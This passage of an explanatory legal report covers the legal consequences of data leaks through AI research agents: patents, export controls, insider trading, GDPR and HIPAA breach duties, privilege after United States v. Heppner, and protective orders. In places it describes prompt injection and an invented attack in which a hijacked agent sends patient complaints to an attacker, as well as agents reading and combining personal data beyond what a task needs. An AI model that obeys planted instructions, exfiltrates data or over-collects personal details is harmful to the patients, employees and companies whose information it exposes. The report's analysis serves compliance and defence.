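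Europe makes an exception if someone published the invention through an "evident abuse" against the applicant, but only if the applicant files in Europe within six months of the publication. An earlier filing in another country doesn't meet this deadline. The exception also doesn't cover mistakes. In one case, the European Patent Office's appeal board refused to apply it after the Brazilian patent office accidentally published an application too early.

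United States law is less strict, giving inventors a year to file after they disclose an invention or after someone who obtained it from them, even by theft, discloses it. The table applies these rules to a draft patent in a scientist's mailbox.

| What happens to the draft | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A thief posts it online | The company has six months to file and must prove the abuse | The company has one year to file |
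| The company's own agent publishes it by mistake | The invention is probably no longer patentable | The company has one year to file |
| A thief keeps it private | The invention normally stays new, but the thief may file first | The same |

If a thief files first, the company can challenge the application but has to prove where the invention came from. A company that discovers a public leak after eight months has missed the European deadline, even if it can prove the theft. Waiting also carries some risk during the one-year American grace period, because a competitor might independently publish something similar before the company files.

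### Export-controlled designs

Export controls are meant to keep material like the stolen drone software from foreign militaries. Sending controlled drawings to a server abroad can itself count as an export, but encryption often prevents this for ordinary cloud storage. Under US rules, transferring unclassified technical data doesn't count as an export if the data stays encrypted to a set standard from sender to recipient and nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries, including China and Russia.

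This exception is unlikely to cover a typical research agent, because the provider's servers must decrypt the drawing for the model to read it. The company therefore needs to know where those servers are and who can see the data on them. The US State Department, which controls weapons exports, has said that a file's contents are released when a foreign person actually opens it, not when they are merely able to. If a provider's abuse filter flagged a chat about missile parts and a foreign reviewer read it, the company might have made an unlicensed export.

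Search queries can also carry controlled data. An engineer might ask an agent to find a supplier for a turbine part, and the agent might put the required temperature and tolerances into a web search. Some of the controlled information may then have gone to a server abroad, even though the part's drawing stayed inside the company. European companies face a similar problem, because EU rules on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses treat sending controlled technology electronically outside the EU as an export.

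US defence contractors generally have to report a cyber incident affecting protected defence information to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it. If the incident involves an AI agent, the contractor has little time to work out which drawings the agent had opened.

### Trading on stolen inside information

Traders were profiting from stolen corporate secrets long before companies had AI agents. In August 2015, US authorities described a scheme in which hackers in Ukraine broke into newswires, the services that distribute companies' press releases. The hackers stole more than 100,000 unpublished releases and passed them to traders, who bought or sold shares in the short time before the news came out. Some traders sent the hackers lists of the announcements they wanted. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, charged 32 people and companies and put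 the profits at more than $100 million.

In December 2016, US prosecutors charged three Chinese citizens with hacking law firms that advised on takeovers. The hackers had copied large amounts of partners' email, learned of unannounced deals, and bought shares in the target companies. Prosecutors said they made more than $4 million.

An agent connected to such a firm's email could have listed its live deals, with prices and expected dates, sparing the thieves a search through gigabytes of messages. The newswire thieves had access to finished announcements, usually only hours or days before publication. A bank's agent might reveal a bid months earlier, giving a trader time to build a position slowly and attract less attention.

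American insider trading law has a gap that may matter for agents. Cases usually depend on a breach of duty, such as a banker betraying a client, and a hacker owes the victim no duty. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a man had allegedly hacked into a server, read a company's poor results before publication and made about $286,000 overnight. The appeals court said that a hacker who gets in by impersonating someone deceives the victim, so trading on the information can be securities fraud. It was less sure about a hacker who only exploits a weakness in software, which might be theft but not deception.

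Someone who uses a stolen access token is probably pretending to be an authorised user. Prompt injection is harder to classify as deception. The attacker disguises planted text as an instruction from the user, but this deceives a model rather than a person, and a defendant could argue that it exploits a software weakness. Prosecutors can avoid the question by charging computer fraud or wire fraud. The question also doesn't arise under the EU ban on insider dealing, which expressly covers people who get inside information through criminal activity.

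A more ordinary case would be an employee of a search supplier who notices a bank's queries about a takeover target and buys the target's shares. The employee owes the supplier a duty not to use its confidential data for private profit, so trading on the queries would breach that duty.

### When a listed company must disclose an incident

Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed US company must publicly report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company that decides on a Monday normally has until Friday. The period starts with the decision rather than the discovery of the incident, but the rule requires the company to decide without unreasonable delay.

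The rule covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so a leak from an agent on an AI provider's servers can fall under it. The SEC has also said that an accidental exposure can be an incident. If an agent published a confidential board paper without being told to, the company could have to report the leak even though there was no attacker.

A company can't judge whether a leak is material without knowing what the agent sent, and it may not have the logs to find out. The content matters more than the amount. Ten thousand routine invoices might be immaterial, while the pump maker's two-page report on faulty sensors could move its share price. The report to investors must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect, but it can omit technical details that would hamper the company's response. The US attorney general can allow a delay to protect national security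 or public safety, but the rule has no similar exception for keeping a takeover secret.

A leak from an AI agent could force a company listed in the EU to announce a takeover bid before it has agreed a price. EU law lets listed companies delay announcing some inside information, such as a planned takeover, only as long as they can keep it confidential. If they can no longer do so, they must publish it as soon as possible.

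Knowledge of a serious leak is inside information until the company reports it. In 2017, an executive at the credit bureau Equifax worked out that his company had suffered a huge data breach and sold his shares before the public knew. He avoided losses of more than $117,000 and later went to prison for insider trading. A company investigating its agent therefore has to restrict share trading by the staff involved and keep the investigation files away from other employees' agents.

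## Personal data of customers and employees

Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person. A leak of it mostly hurts customers, patients and employees, who usually had no say in whether the company used an agent, whereas a leak of trade secrets mostly hurts the company that owns them.

### How a leak harms people

In October 2020, a criminal emailed patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and demanded money to keep their therapy notes private. The criminal had stolen the records of about 33,000 patients. An AI agent with access to patient records could expose the same kind of material, although the Vastaamo theft didn't involve AI. Patients can't replace a leaked medical history the way a company can replace a leaked password.

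One broad question can bring together personal details that a company normally keeps apart. Suppose a manager at an energy company asks an agent why customers in Lyon are leaving. The agent searches the billing system, transcripts of support calls and engineers' notes. One customer is behind on her bills, told the call centre that she had left a violent husband, and gave an engineer her new address. Different staff knew each of these facts, but the agent now has all three beside her name. It may use her as a typical case in its report, even though the manager only needed to know how many customers left because of debt. If the report leaks, her husband could find her.

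An agent asked why a team keeps missing deadlines may read employees' sick notes, performance reviews and private messages. It may also infer from a team member's calendar that they are having cancer treatment, which nobody at work knew about.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that lets an agent search its customer records is the controller. Its AI provider is normally a processor, which handles the data on the company's behalf. The table shows the duties that agents make hardest to meet.

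| Duty | What the GDPR requires | How an agent could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation (Article 5) | Collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and don't use it in ways incompatible with them | It uses patients' complaints to work out a takeover price |
| Data minimisation (Article 5) | Use only data that is relevant and necessary for the purpose | It opens 40 customer files to find one renewal date |
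| Security (Articles 5 and 32) | Protect data with measures appropriate to the risk | It runs with a manager's access to folders the task doesn't need |
| Contract with the provider (Article 28) | Have a contract under which the provider follows documented instructions, keeps data confidential and deletes or returns it at the end | An employee connects a work mailbox to a personal AI account, which has no such contract |
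| Transfers abroad (Articles 44 to 49) | Send data outside the European Economic Area only on a legal basis, such as an official finding that the country protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses | It puts a customer's name in a query to a server abroad |

The rules are stricter for health data, trade union membership and several other sensitive categories. A company needs a specific exception to use such data, and a general business interest isn't one. Mailboxes are a problem because employees email their managers about illness, and an agent can retrieve those messages while searching for something else.

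A company can break the security rules just by giving accounts too much access. In 2018, Portugal's regulator fined a hospital in Barreiro €400,000, partly because 985 accounts had a doctor's access to patient records although the hospital employed only 296 doctors. An AI agent running on one of the surplus accounts would have had the same access.

A contract with the AI provider may not cover everything the agent does. Microsoft's data protection addendum, for example, doesn't cover Copilot's web queries, which can contain personal data such as a manager's name. If the provider uses the data for its own purposes, such as training a model, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

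### Can an agent choose its own sources lawfully?

Under the GDPR, a company can sometimes reuse personal data for a new purpose without consent. It has to consider, among other things, how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, what the people concerned would expect, how sensitive the data is, and how the new use could affect those people.

The insulin pump maker collected complaints to investigate faults. Matching them to batch 7 sensors is very close to that purpose, and most patients would want the company to do it. Using them to negotiate a lower price with the supplier is further from that purpose. A count of complaints per batch would probably be acceptable in the negotiation, since it contains no names, but the patients' names and symptoms should not be used.

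An agent doesn't normally make this distinction. It opens a file because the file looks relevant to the question, and the complaints were highly relevant to the price.

Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest that agents systematically read too much. A company could reply that an analyst looking for a contract also opens the wrong folders, and that the law surely allows some reading to find out what is necessary, but this is a fair defense only of opening an occasional irrelevant file. An analyst also closes the wrong file, whereas an agent's copy stays in its context and perhaps in the provider's logs.

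The company must also be able to show that it complies. A log of the files the agent opened doesn't prove that anyone decided beforehand that those files suited the purpose. The company can't solve this by declaring a very broad purpose, either. In 2013, EU regulators listed "future research" among the purposes that are usually too vague without more detail.

An agent therefore probably can't satisfy purpose limitation reliably if it can search everything a manager can open, but it probably can if it is limited to sources the company has already checked. The pump maker could give its acquisitions agent the supplier files and a table showing the number of complaints per batch, and keep the complaints in a separate system. The agent could still search its sources in any order and follow up on what it found. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

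### Regulators' papers on agents

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The new risks it lists include agents that process more personal information than their task needs, agents that infer sensitive facts nobody asked for, and purposes "set too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks". It also warns against connecting an agent to databases it doesn't need. The ICO holds organisations responsible for the agents they deploy, however independently those agents work. But Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that the report is explicitly early thinking, not formal guidance.

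Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that both "irrational rejection" and uncritical acceptance of agents can do harm. The guide treats an agent as a means of processing data, so a company has to assess each use of an agent separately. According to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026), the regulator thinks adding an agent to a service usually changes the processing enough for the company to review its compliance again. A company that connects an agent to its customer database can't simply rely on the assessment it made when it bought the database.

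The AEPD's guide lists several threats that arise even when the company has authorised the agent's work, including having no policy on which data the agent can access, keeping data too long, and leaving all responsibility to the user or a human supervisor. It recommends dividing up the agent's memory and setting strict retention periods. When another company supplies the agent, the controller has to design and document the data flows, as Iglesias explains in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*.

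The guide also includes a "Rule of 2". In the version Meta published in 2025, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the three "Lethal Trifecta" abilities, and changing things counts the same as communicating externally. A research agent connected to both a mailbox and the web would therefore need supervision.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the large technology companies in the EU. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, it said that connecting an agent to email or private messages gives the agent access to private data "on an unprecedented scale". It was also concerned about the people at the other end of those messages, who probably don't know that an agent may read them. The statement is mostly about training AI models, so it doesn't settle whether a company may let an agent search its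 customer mail. But the concern applies there too, because a customer who emails a complaint usually expects a person in the complaints department to read it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national regulators agree common positions, appears to have issued no guidelines on agents. An outside expert's April 2025 report for the EDPB discusses them but doesn't state the EDPB's own view. The closest recent document is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft about collecting web data to train models. To minimise the data collected, the EDPB suggests defining precise collection criteria in advance and filtering out certain categories of data. A company could do the same for an agent's connectors, but it would be hard to set precise criteria for searches that the agent chooses as it goes.

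### When a leak becomes a reportable breach

Unauthorised reading of personal data can be a breach even if nobody copies or misuses the data. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. In 2019, the Dutch regulator fined the HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, €460,000 for poor internal security after dozens of employees looked at a well-known patient's records without needing to. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000.

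It is less clear what counts as unauthorised when an agent does the reading. The table gives the likely answers.

| What happened | Is it a breach? | Whom the company must tell |
|---|---|---|
| An agent opens files that its user may read but the task didn't need, and nobody else sees them | Probably not, though it may violate data minimisation | Nobody |
| An agent's report shows sick notes to a manager who had no right to see them | Yes | The regulator, unless the company can show that a risk to the employees is unlikely |
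| A test agent from an AI developer gets into the company's records, as CERT-In reported in India | Yes | The regulator, unless a risk is unlikely; the people concerned if the risk is high |
| An outsider takes patient complaints through a hijacked agent | Yes | The regulator and the patients |

A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must tell the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

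People can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that fear of misuse after a breach can itself be damage. It also held in that case that a successful attack doesn't prove the security was inadequate, but the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. A company would find that hard to prove if it had given an agent access to every folder for convenience.

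### The digital omnibus and the 72-hour rule

The 72-hour rule still applies, but the European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025 as part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. Companies would have 96 hours to report a breach, and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). Bright Defense sells compliance services, but its account matches the other descriptions of the proposal. The EDPB and the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions supported both changes in February 2026.

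The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October. Their position also includes the 96-hour deadline (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). None of the package is law yet, because the European Parliament hasn't agreed its own version (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Parliament should agree its version in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The two sides then have to negotiate a final text.

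The higher threshold would probably matter more than the extra day. If an agent shows one manager the salaries of 20 colleagues, the company may have to report this today, but probably wouldn't under the proposal. It would still need to record the incident, according to a May draft by the Council of the EU (2026). The draft would also make processors share the duty to build data protection into their services, which currently falls on controllers. This would put some direct legal pressure on AI providers, but the draft predates the October position and may not reflect the final text.

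### An invented example: a leak found forty days late

Suppose the pump maker is based in the EU, and an attack like ShadowLeak makes its agent send the patient complaints to the attacker's server. The AI provider finds the suspicious connection weeks later while investigating another customer's case.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 3 September | The agent sends out the complaints | The breach occurs, but no deadline is running |
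| Saturday 3 October | The provider deletes the text of the run under its 30-day schedule | Evidence disappears |
| Monday 12 October | The provider confirms that an attacker controlled the server | The provider must tell the company without undue delay |
| Tuesday 13 October, 10:00 | The provider tells the company | The company's 72 hours start |
| Friday 16 October, 10:00 | The company has sent a first report | The 72 hours end |

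The notification period starts on day 40 because it runs from when the company becomes aware of the breach. The EDPB's guidelines on breach notification treat a controller as aware when it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and normally from the moment its processor informs it of a breach. If the company had found an odd log entry itself, it could have investigated briefly before the period started, but it couldn't have put off the investigation for a week to gain time.

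The company's report is on time, so it doesn't need to justify a late notification. The regulator will still ask why nobody noticed the breach for forty days, and may treat that gap as evidence of weak security. If the omnibus proposal were law, the deadline would be 10:00 on Saturday. The company would still have to report, because a stranger having patients' names and symptoms probably creates a high risk.

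The first report has to describe the breach and its likely consequences, with approximate numbers of people and records where possible. It also has to give a contact and list the measures the company has taken or plans to take. On Friday the company might write that up to 14 patients are affected, that the data includes names, symptoms and pump serial numbers, and that the patients could face blackmail or fraud. It could also report that it has disconnected the mailbox, cancelled the agent's access token and asked the provider to preserve its remaining logs. The GDPR allows the company to add details later, so it shouldn't wait for a complete account.

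The company must also tell the patients in plain language and without undue delay, though there is no fixed deadline. If it identifies them on Wednesday, it has little reason to wait until Friday's report to write to them. If some of them live in the UK, the company may also have to report to the ICO, because the UK has its own version of the GDPR with the same 72-hour limit.

The company's own logs can show which complaints the agent opened, if its systems record individual files. That gives the most that could have leaked from them. But the agent ran on the provider's servers, so only the provider can establish:

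- when the agent contacted the attacker's server, and how often
- what text it sent
- whether earlier runs contacted the same server
- whether the attacker also planted instructions in the agent's stored memory.

In this example, the text disappeared ten days before the company heard of the leak. The provider may still have a record of the connections, with times and amounts of data. An outgoing request of a few hundred characters could hardly have contained all 14 complaints, but the record wouldn't show which patient's details were in it, so the company would have to assume that the breach affected all 14. A company that wants to know more precisely which patients were affected has to agree with its provider beforehand how long the provider will keep such logs and how quickly the company can get them. A general promise to notify "without undue delay" doesn't guarantee either.

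### Health data in the United States, and India's new law

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It might not cover the pump maker, although it would cover a hospital that held the same complaints. A hospital that lets an outside AI provider process patient records needs a contract called a business associate agreement. The hospital must also generally limit the data to the minimum necessary, but this limit doesn't apply to providers treating a patient.

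Under HIPAA, unauthorised reading of health data counts as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The law exempts staff who open a record by accident, in good faith and within their authority, if nothing improper follows. Congress wrote this exception for people, and it is unclear how far it would cover an AI agent.

The hospital has to tell patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If more than 500 residents of one state are affected, it also has to tell prominent local media. The 60 days can start earlier than the GDPR's 72 hours, because under HIPAA they run from the day the organisation would have known about the breach with reasonable diligence. If a competent check of the logs would have revealed the leak on day 5, a hospital that found it on day 40 has 25 days left.

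India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires companies to report every personal data breach, however trivial. They must tell the Data Protection Board and every affected person without delay, then give the Board a fuller report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The definition of a breach includes unauthorised processing that compromises confidentiality, so it probably covers the test agents in CERT-In's advisory. Under the rules published in November 2025, these duties begin in May 2027. The rules also require companies to keep relevant logs for a year, which would help with a leak found forty days late. India's separate cybersecurity rules already require organisations to report many incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them.

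### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have fined a company over what its research agent did with personal data. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking principles such as purpose limitation. For failures of security or notification, the limit is €10 million or 2%. Actual fines are often far smaller. Finland's regulator fined Vastaamo €608,000, partly because the company hadn't reported its data breach in time.

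*Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) describes a breach, now under investigation by Spain's regulator, in which an attacker's agent altered personal records and took invoice data. The account comes from the victim company's notification, and the regulator says it needs further analysis. Any penalty would probably depend on how well the company had protected its systems.

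Two American lawsuits concern AI assistants that read or record private communications. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in August 2025, a man without an Otter account accused the company of recording a meeting he attended and using such recordings to train its AI. *Thele v. Google*, filed that November, accused Google of switching on its Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet without users' consent. Both cases are about consent, which would also be the first question if a company's agent searched customers' emails.

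Ireland's Data Protection Commission has achieved the most concrete result, without a fine. It told several technology companies that their plans to train models on data that agents extracted from private messages would break the GDPR, and the companies promised not to do so. The regulator didn't name them, but said it would check that they kept the promise. It also expects more cases involving agents, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

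## Legal privilege, court orders and contractual secrecy

The documents in the pump maker example included a lawyer's memo about who would pay for a recall. If an injured patient sued, the company could normally withhold the memo under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. But if the company used an agent, a court might decide that the company gave up the privilege by letting an AI provider's system read the memo, even if the memo was never stolen or leaked.

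In February 2026, American courts began to rule on whether a person's own exchanges with an AI system are protected from disclosure to the opposing side in a case. No court appears to have ruled on a privileged document that leaked through an AI agent, so older cases about stolen papers and misdirected files are the best guide.

### United States v. Heppner

In 2025, Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. Without his lawyers suggesting it, he used Claude to write reports on what the government might charge and how he could respond. FBI agents searched his home in November and seized about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges. Prosecutors, who accuse him of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, asked the court for permission to read the documents.

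The judge granted the motion on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) explained that privilege requires a communication to be between a client and a lawyer, to be intended to be confidential and kept so, and to be for the purpose of legal advice. He found that the documents failed at least two of these requirements and probably all three.

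The judge said the fact that Claude isn't a lawyer was enough to defeat the privilege claim. Some commentators had argued that this didn't matter because typing into Claude is like typing into an online word processor, but the judge replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either.

He also found that the exchanges weren't confidential. In its privacy policy at the time, Anthropic told users that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used both for training, and might disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. The judge therefore concluded that Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

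The judge found the purpose of the exchanges harder to decide. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but they conceded that they hadn't told him to. The judge therefore asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude tells users that it can't give any. Heppner later shared the documents with his lawyers, but sending an unprivileged document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged.

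The result might have been different if the lawyers had directed the work. Rakoff wrote that Claude "might arguably" then have acted like a trained professional working as the lawyer's agent, but he did not decide the point. American courts have accepted that privilege can cover such agents since *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which concerned a law firm's accountant who helped it understand a client's affairs. Such an accountant is also expected to keep the client's secrets, so a court that extended *Kovel* to AI would probably still look at the provider's terms.

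A footnote in the opinion may matter more to companies than the main ruling. Heppner had typed some information from his lawyers into Claude. The judge wrote that even if it had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. A research agent connected to a manager's mailbox may read hundreds of emails from lawyers. If the footnote applied to every kind of AI account, the company could lose the privilege in each of those emails the agent opened.

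### The critique in Lawfare

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Lawfare, 2026), Curl and Kshirsagar agree that Heppner should have lost. They compare him to someone who looks up defence strategies on Google, or asks a knowledgeable friend, and later gives the notes to a lawyer. But they think that once the judge had found that no lawyer was involved, he should not have gone on to rule on confidentiality.

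They object that the judge treated a privacy policy as decisive. Companies already keep privileged documents with cloud providers whose terms, they say, resemble Anthropic's, and courts don't treat this as giving up privilege if the provider takes reasonable steps to protect the documents. They also cite a 2024 appeals court ruling that Google's terms of service did not end a user's reasonable expectation of privacy in his email. They argue that courts should ask whether the person prepared the material for a lawyer and took reasonable steps to keep it confidential.

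This argument is persuasive for stored documents, because an AI tool and a file store may run on the same servers with the same protections. It is less persuasive for an account that allows training. Curl and Kshirsagar acknowledge that it is an open question whether memorising a document during training counts as disclosing it.

### Work product

Heppner also claimed the documents were work product, which is material prepared for litigation that the other side normally cannot obtain. Rakoff rejected this because the protection exists mainly for lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents, and at the time he wrote them, they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. A magistrate judge in the same court had taken a broader view of the protection in 2021, and Rakoff said he disagreed with it.

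On the same day as that bench ruling, Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in Michigan, reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The defendants wanted material about the AI use of the plaintiff, who was representing herself. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product Protection*, Patti denied their request, writing that AI programs "are tools, not persons". He warned that if uploading text to an AI platform waived work product protection, almost no modern way of drafting a document would be safe. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that he did not rule on attorney-client privilege.

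The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Sharing a privileged communication with almost any outsider can end the privilege, but a party usually loses work product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get it, and an AI provider isn't an opponent. Rakoff did not hold that the user waived work product protection by using Claude, because he found that the documents never had that protection.

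Later rulings have mostly followed *Warner*. On 3 June 2026, a Texas judge privately reviewed a company executive's ChatGPT conversations about his own case and found that they could be protected, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The next day, a New York trial judge blocked a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account. The law firm Jones Walker reports that she found that using an AI tool does not waive confidentiality or work product protection. That finding is hard to reconcile with Rakoff's reasoning on confidentiality.

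Work product protection does not cover everything about how someone used AI. The Texas judge ordered the executive to identify every one of the other side's documents that he had given to ChatGPT, as ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) reports. In another case, a federal judge held that the prompts an expert witness's team used to choose documents for her were part of the basis for her opinions, so the other side was entitled to them. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts, according to *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) by Minerva26, which sells research tools to lawyers who handle electronic evidence.

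### Business accounts

No court appears to have decided whether a business account preserves attorney-client privilege. Rakoff described Claude as "publicly available", which law firms generally take to mean a consumer account. Baker Botts' *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged* lists situations he did not address, including business contracts that promise confidentiality and rule out training. Such a contract would answer his objection to Anthropic's privacy policy.

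Confidentiality alone would not resolve the judge's other objections in Heppner. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) warns that a discussion of legal strategy doesn't become privileged just by taking place on a confidential company platform. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the ruling's logic also applies to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. It suggests that companies set up such tools as agents of their lawyers and have lawyers supervise their use.

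The pump maker's position therefore depends on whether its agent reads legal advice or produces new analysis. If the agent reads the lawyer's memo under a business contract, the privilege probably survives, because the memo was already privileged and the provider's role is similar to that of a file-storage company. But if a purchasing manager asks the agent whether the company could be liable for the wrong doses, the answer probably isn't privileged on any kind of account, because no lawyer is involved. If patients have already threatened to sue, a court that follows *Warner* might protect the answer as work product. The company would have a stronger claim if its lawyer had asked for the analysis.

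A company can share legal advice with employees who need it, but it may lose its privilege in that advice if the head of acquisitions sends a bank an agent's report that quotes the lawyer's memo. The same rule applied long before AI, but an agent makes the mistake easier to make because it can put one sentence of legal advice in the middle of a page about prices.

### Airbnb v. Tillman

In litigation, companies often have to give confidential documents to their opponents. A protective order is a court order that limits how the parties may use those documents. The leading decision on AI agents and protective orders is *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided in Kansas on 2 December 2026. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes the 24-page ruling.

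Airbnb sued Alan Tillman, who represented himself, in a Kansas court over trademarks. The court had recently added an optional paragraph on AI to its standard protective order, requiring anyone who submitted confidential documents to an AI tool to ensure certain safeguards. The parties made this paragraph stricter by requiring a party that intended to submit such documents to first certify in writing that it could delete them from the tool when the case ended, that no unauthorised person could see them and that the environment was secure.

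Airbnb then gave Tillman marketing data, settlement agreements, an expert's report and other confidential documents. In April, it reminded him by email of the procedures he had to follow before "uploading" any of them to an AI tool, and he promised to comply. In July, he testified that he had used ChatGPT to help draft nearly every document in the case, but insisted that "nothing has been uploaded".

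Tillman kept the files in a folder on his own hard drive and had given OpenAI's Codex agent access to that folder. The agent ran in a desktop workspace tied to his ChatGPT account and could open the files when it worked on the case. He admitted that AI had examined the expert's report. He later said that the account had been at the Business level or higher throughout the case.

Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that Tillman submitted the files when he gave Codex access to them. Tillman had proposed adding a definition to the order under which a file would count as submitted if an AI program intentionally selected, retrieved, indexed or reviewed it, even if the file stayed on his computer. The judge declined to add it and pointed out that his own definition covered what he had done.

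The ruling fits the way these agents work. The model normally runs on the provider's computers, so a file's contents can travel to the provider while the file itself stays on a hard drive. But the judge seems to have relied on Codex's access to the whole folder, and some of the files may never have left Tillman's computer. On that reading, a company could breach a similar order as soon as it connects a file store containing an opponent's documents, before the agent opens any of them.

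Tillman also couldn't give the certificate the order required. He said he could delete his own folder and the results saved on his computer, but could not "independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". Most companies are in the same position, because they can show a court what their provider has promised but can't inspect its backups.

The judge permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential documents and ordered him to move them out of his AI tools' reach, with deadlines between 9 and 31 December. He must also pay Airbnb's reasonable costs of arguing for sanctions. The judge refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case and did not strike out the documents he had filed with its help. Either side can still file objections with the district judge. The decision interprets one unusually strict clause, and Tillman's admission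 about the expert's report made the case easier to decide than one where nobody knows what the agent opened.

### Morgan v. V2X and Jeffries v. Harcros

In an employment case in Colorado, Archie Morgan, who also represented himself, wanted to keep using AI on his former employer's confidential documents. In *Morgan v. V2X*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) agreed with *Warner* that his AI work could be protected work product. The judge compared AI tools to email, which also passes through other companies' systems without losing all confidentiality. But she required Morgan to name the tool he had used, because the name revealed nothing about his strategy and the employer needed it to find out where its documents had gone.

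*Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, involves much larger amounts of material. People who live within three miles of a chemical plant are suing the companies that have owned it. The protective order already limited the use of AI on confidential documents, and the companies asked for the same limits on everything exchanged before trial. Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell agreed in an order dated 25 March 2026.

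| Case | Documents covered | Conditions for using AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Airbnb v. Tillman* | Confidential | The user certifies deletion, restricted access and a secure environment in advance |
| *Morgan v. V2X* | Confidential | The provider's contract bans training and most disclosure to others and allows deletion on request; the user keeps proof |
| *Jeffries v. Harcros* | All documents exchanged before trial | The user gives notice, uses a secure tool, prevents most training and deletes the documents at the end |

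A company with a business account could meet the conditions in *Morgan* most easily, because they depend on a contract it can show the court. Dominguez Braswell recognised that the conditions would rule out most free and cheap AI tools, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. She warned the parties not to mark too many documents as confidential.

A research agent could still break the *Morgan* conditions through its web searches. Under those conditions, the provider may pass confidential text to another company only if the service can't work otherwise, and that company must accept duties as strict as the court's. Microsoft's data protection addendum doesn't cover Copilot's web queries. If the agent put a detail from an opponent's document into a query, the user would have to show that some other promise was strict enough. Turning web search off would be safer.

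In *Jeffries*, the residents objected that they could legally post the non-confidential documents on a public website, so giving them to ChatGPT could do no greater harm. Mitchell replied that AI tools gather information on a far larger scale and that nobody can effectively retrieve it. She also feared that companies would hand over fewer documents if opponents could put everything into public AI tools.

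Her concern about companies' incentives is convincing, but some of her other reasoning is weaker. She assumes in the order that public AI tools learn from whatever users submit, although ChatGPT users can switch this off. The residents had not challenged the technical claims in detail. She also treats consent as the main requirement of European privacy law, when it is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data.

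Courts are unlikely to settle on one rule soon. In *Litton v. Roblox*, a California judge refused to add AI terms to a protective order because the judge's standing order already covered AI, according to eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026). A company therefore has to check the order in each case before connecting an agent to the files.

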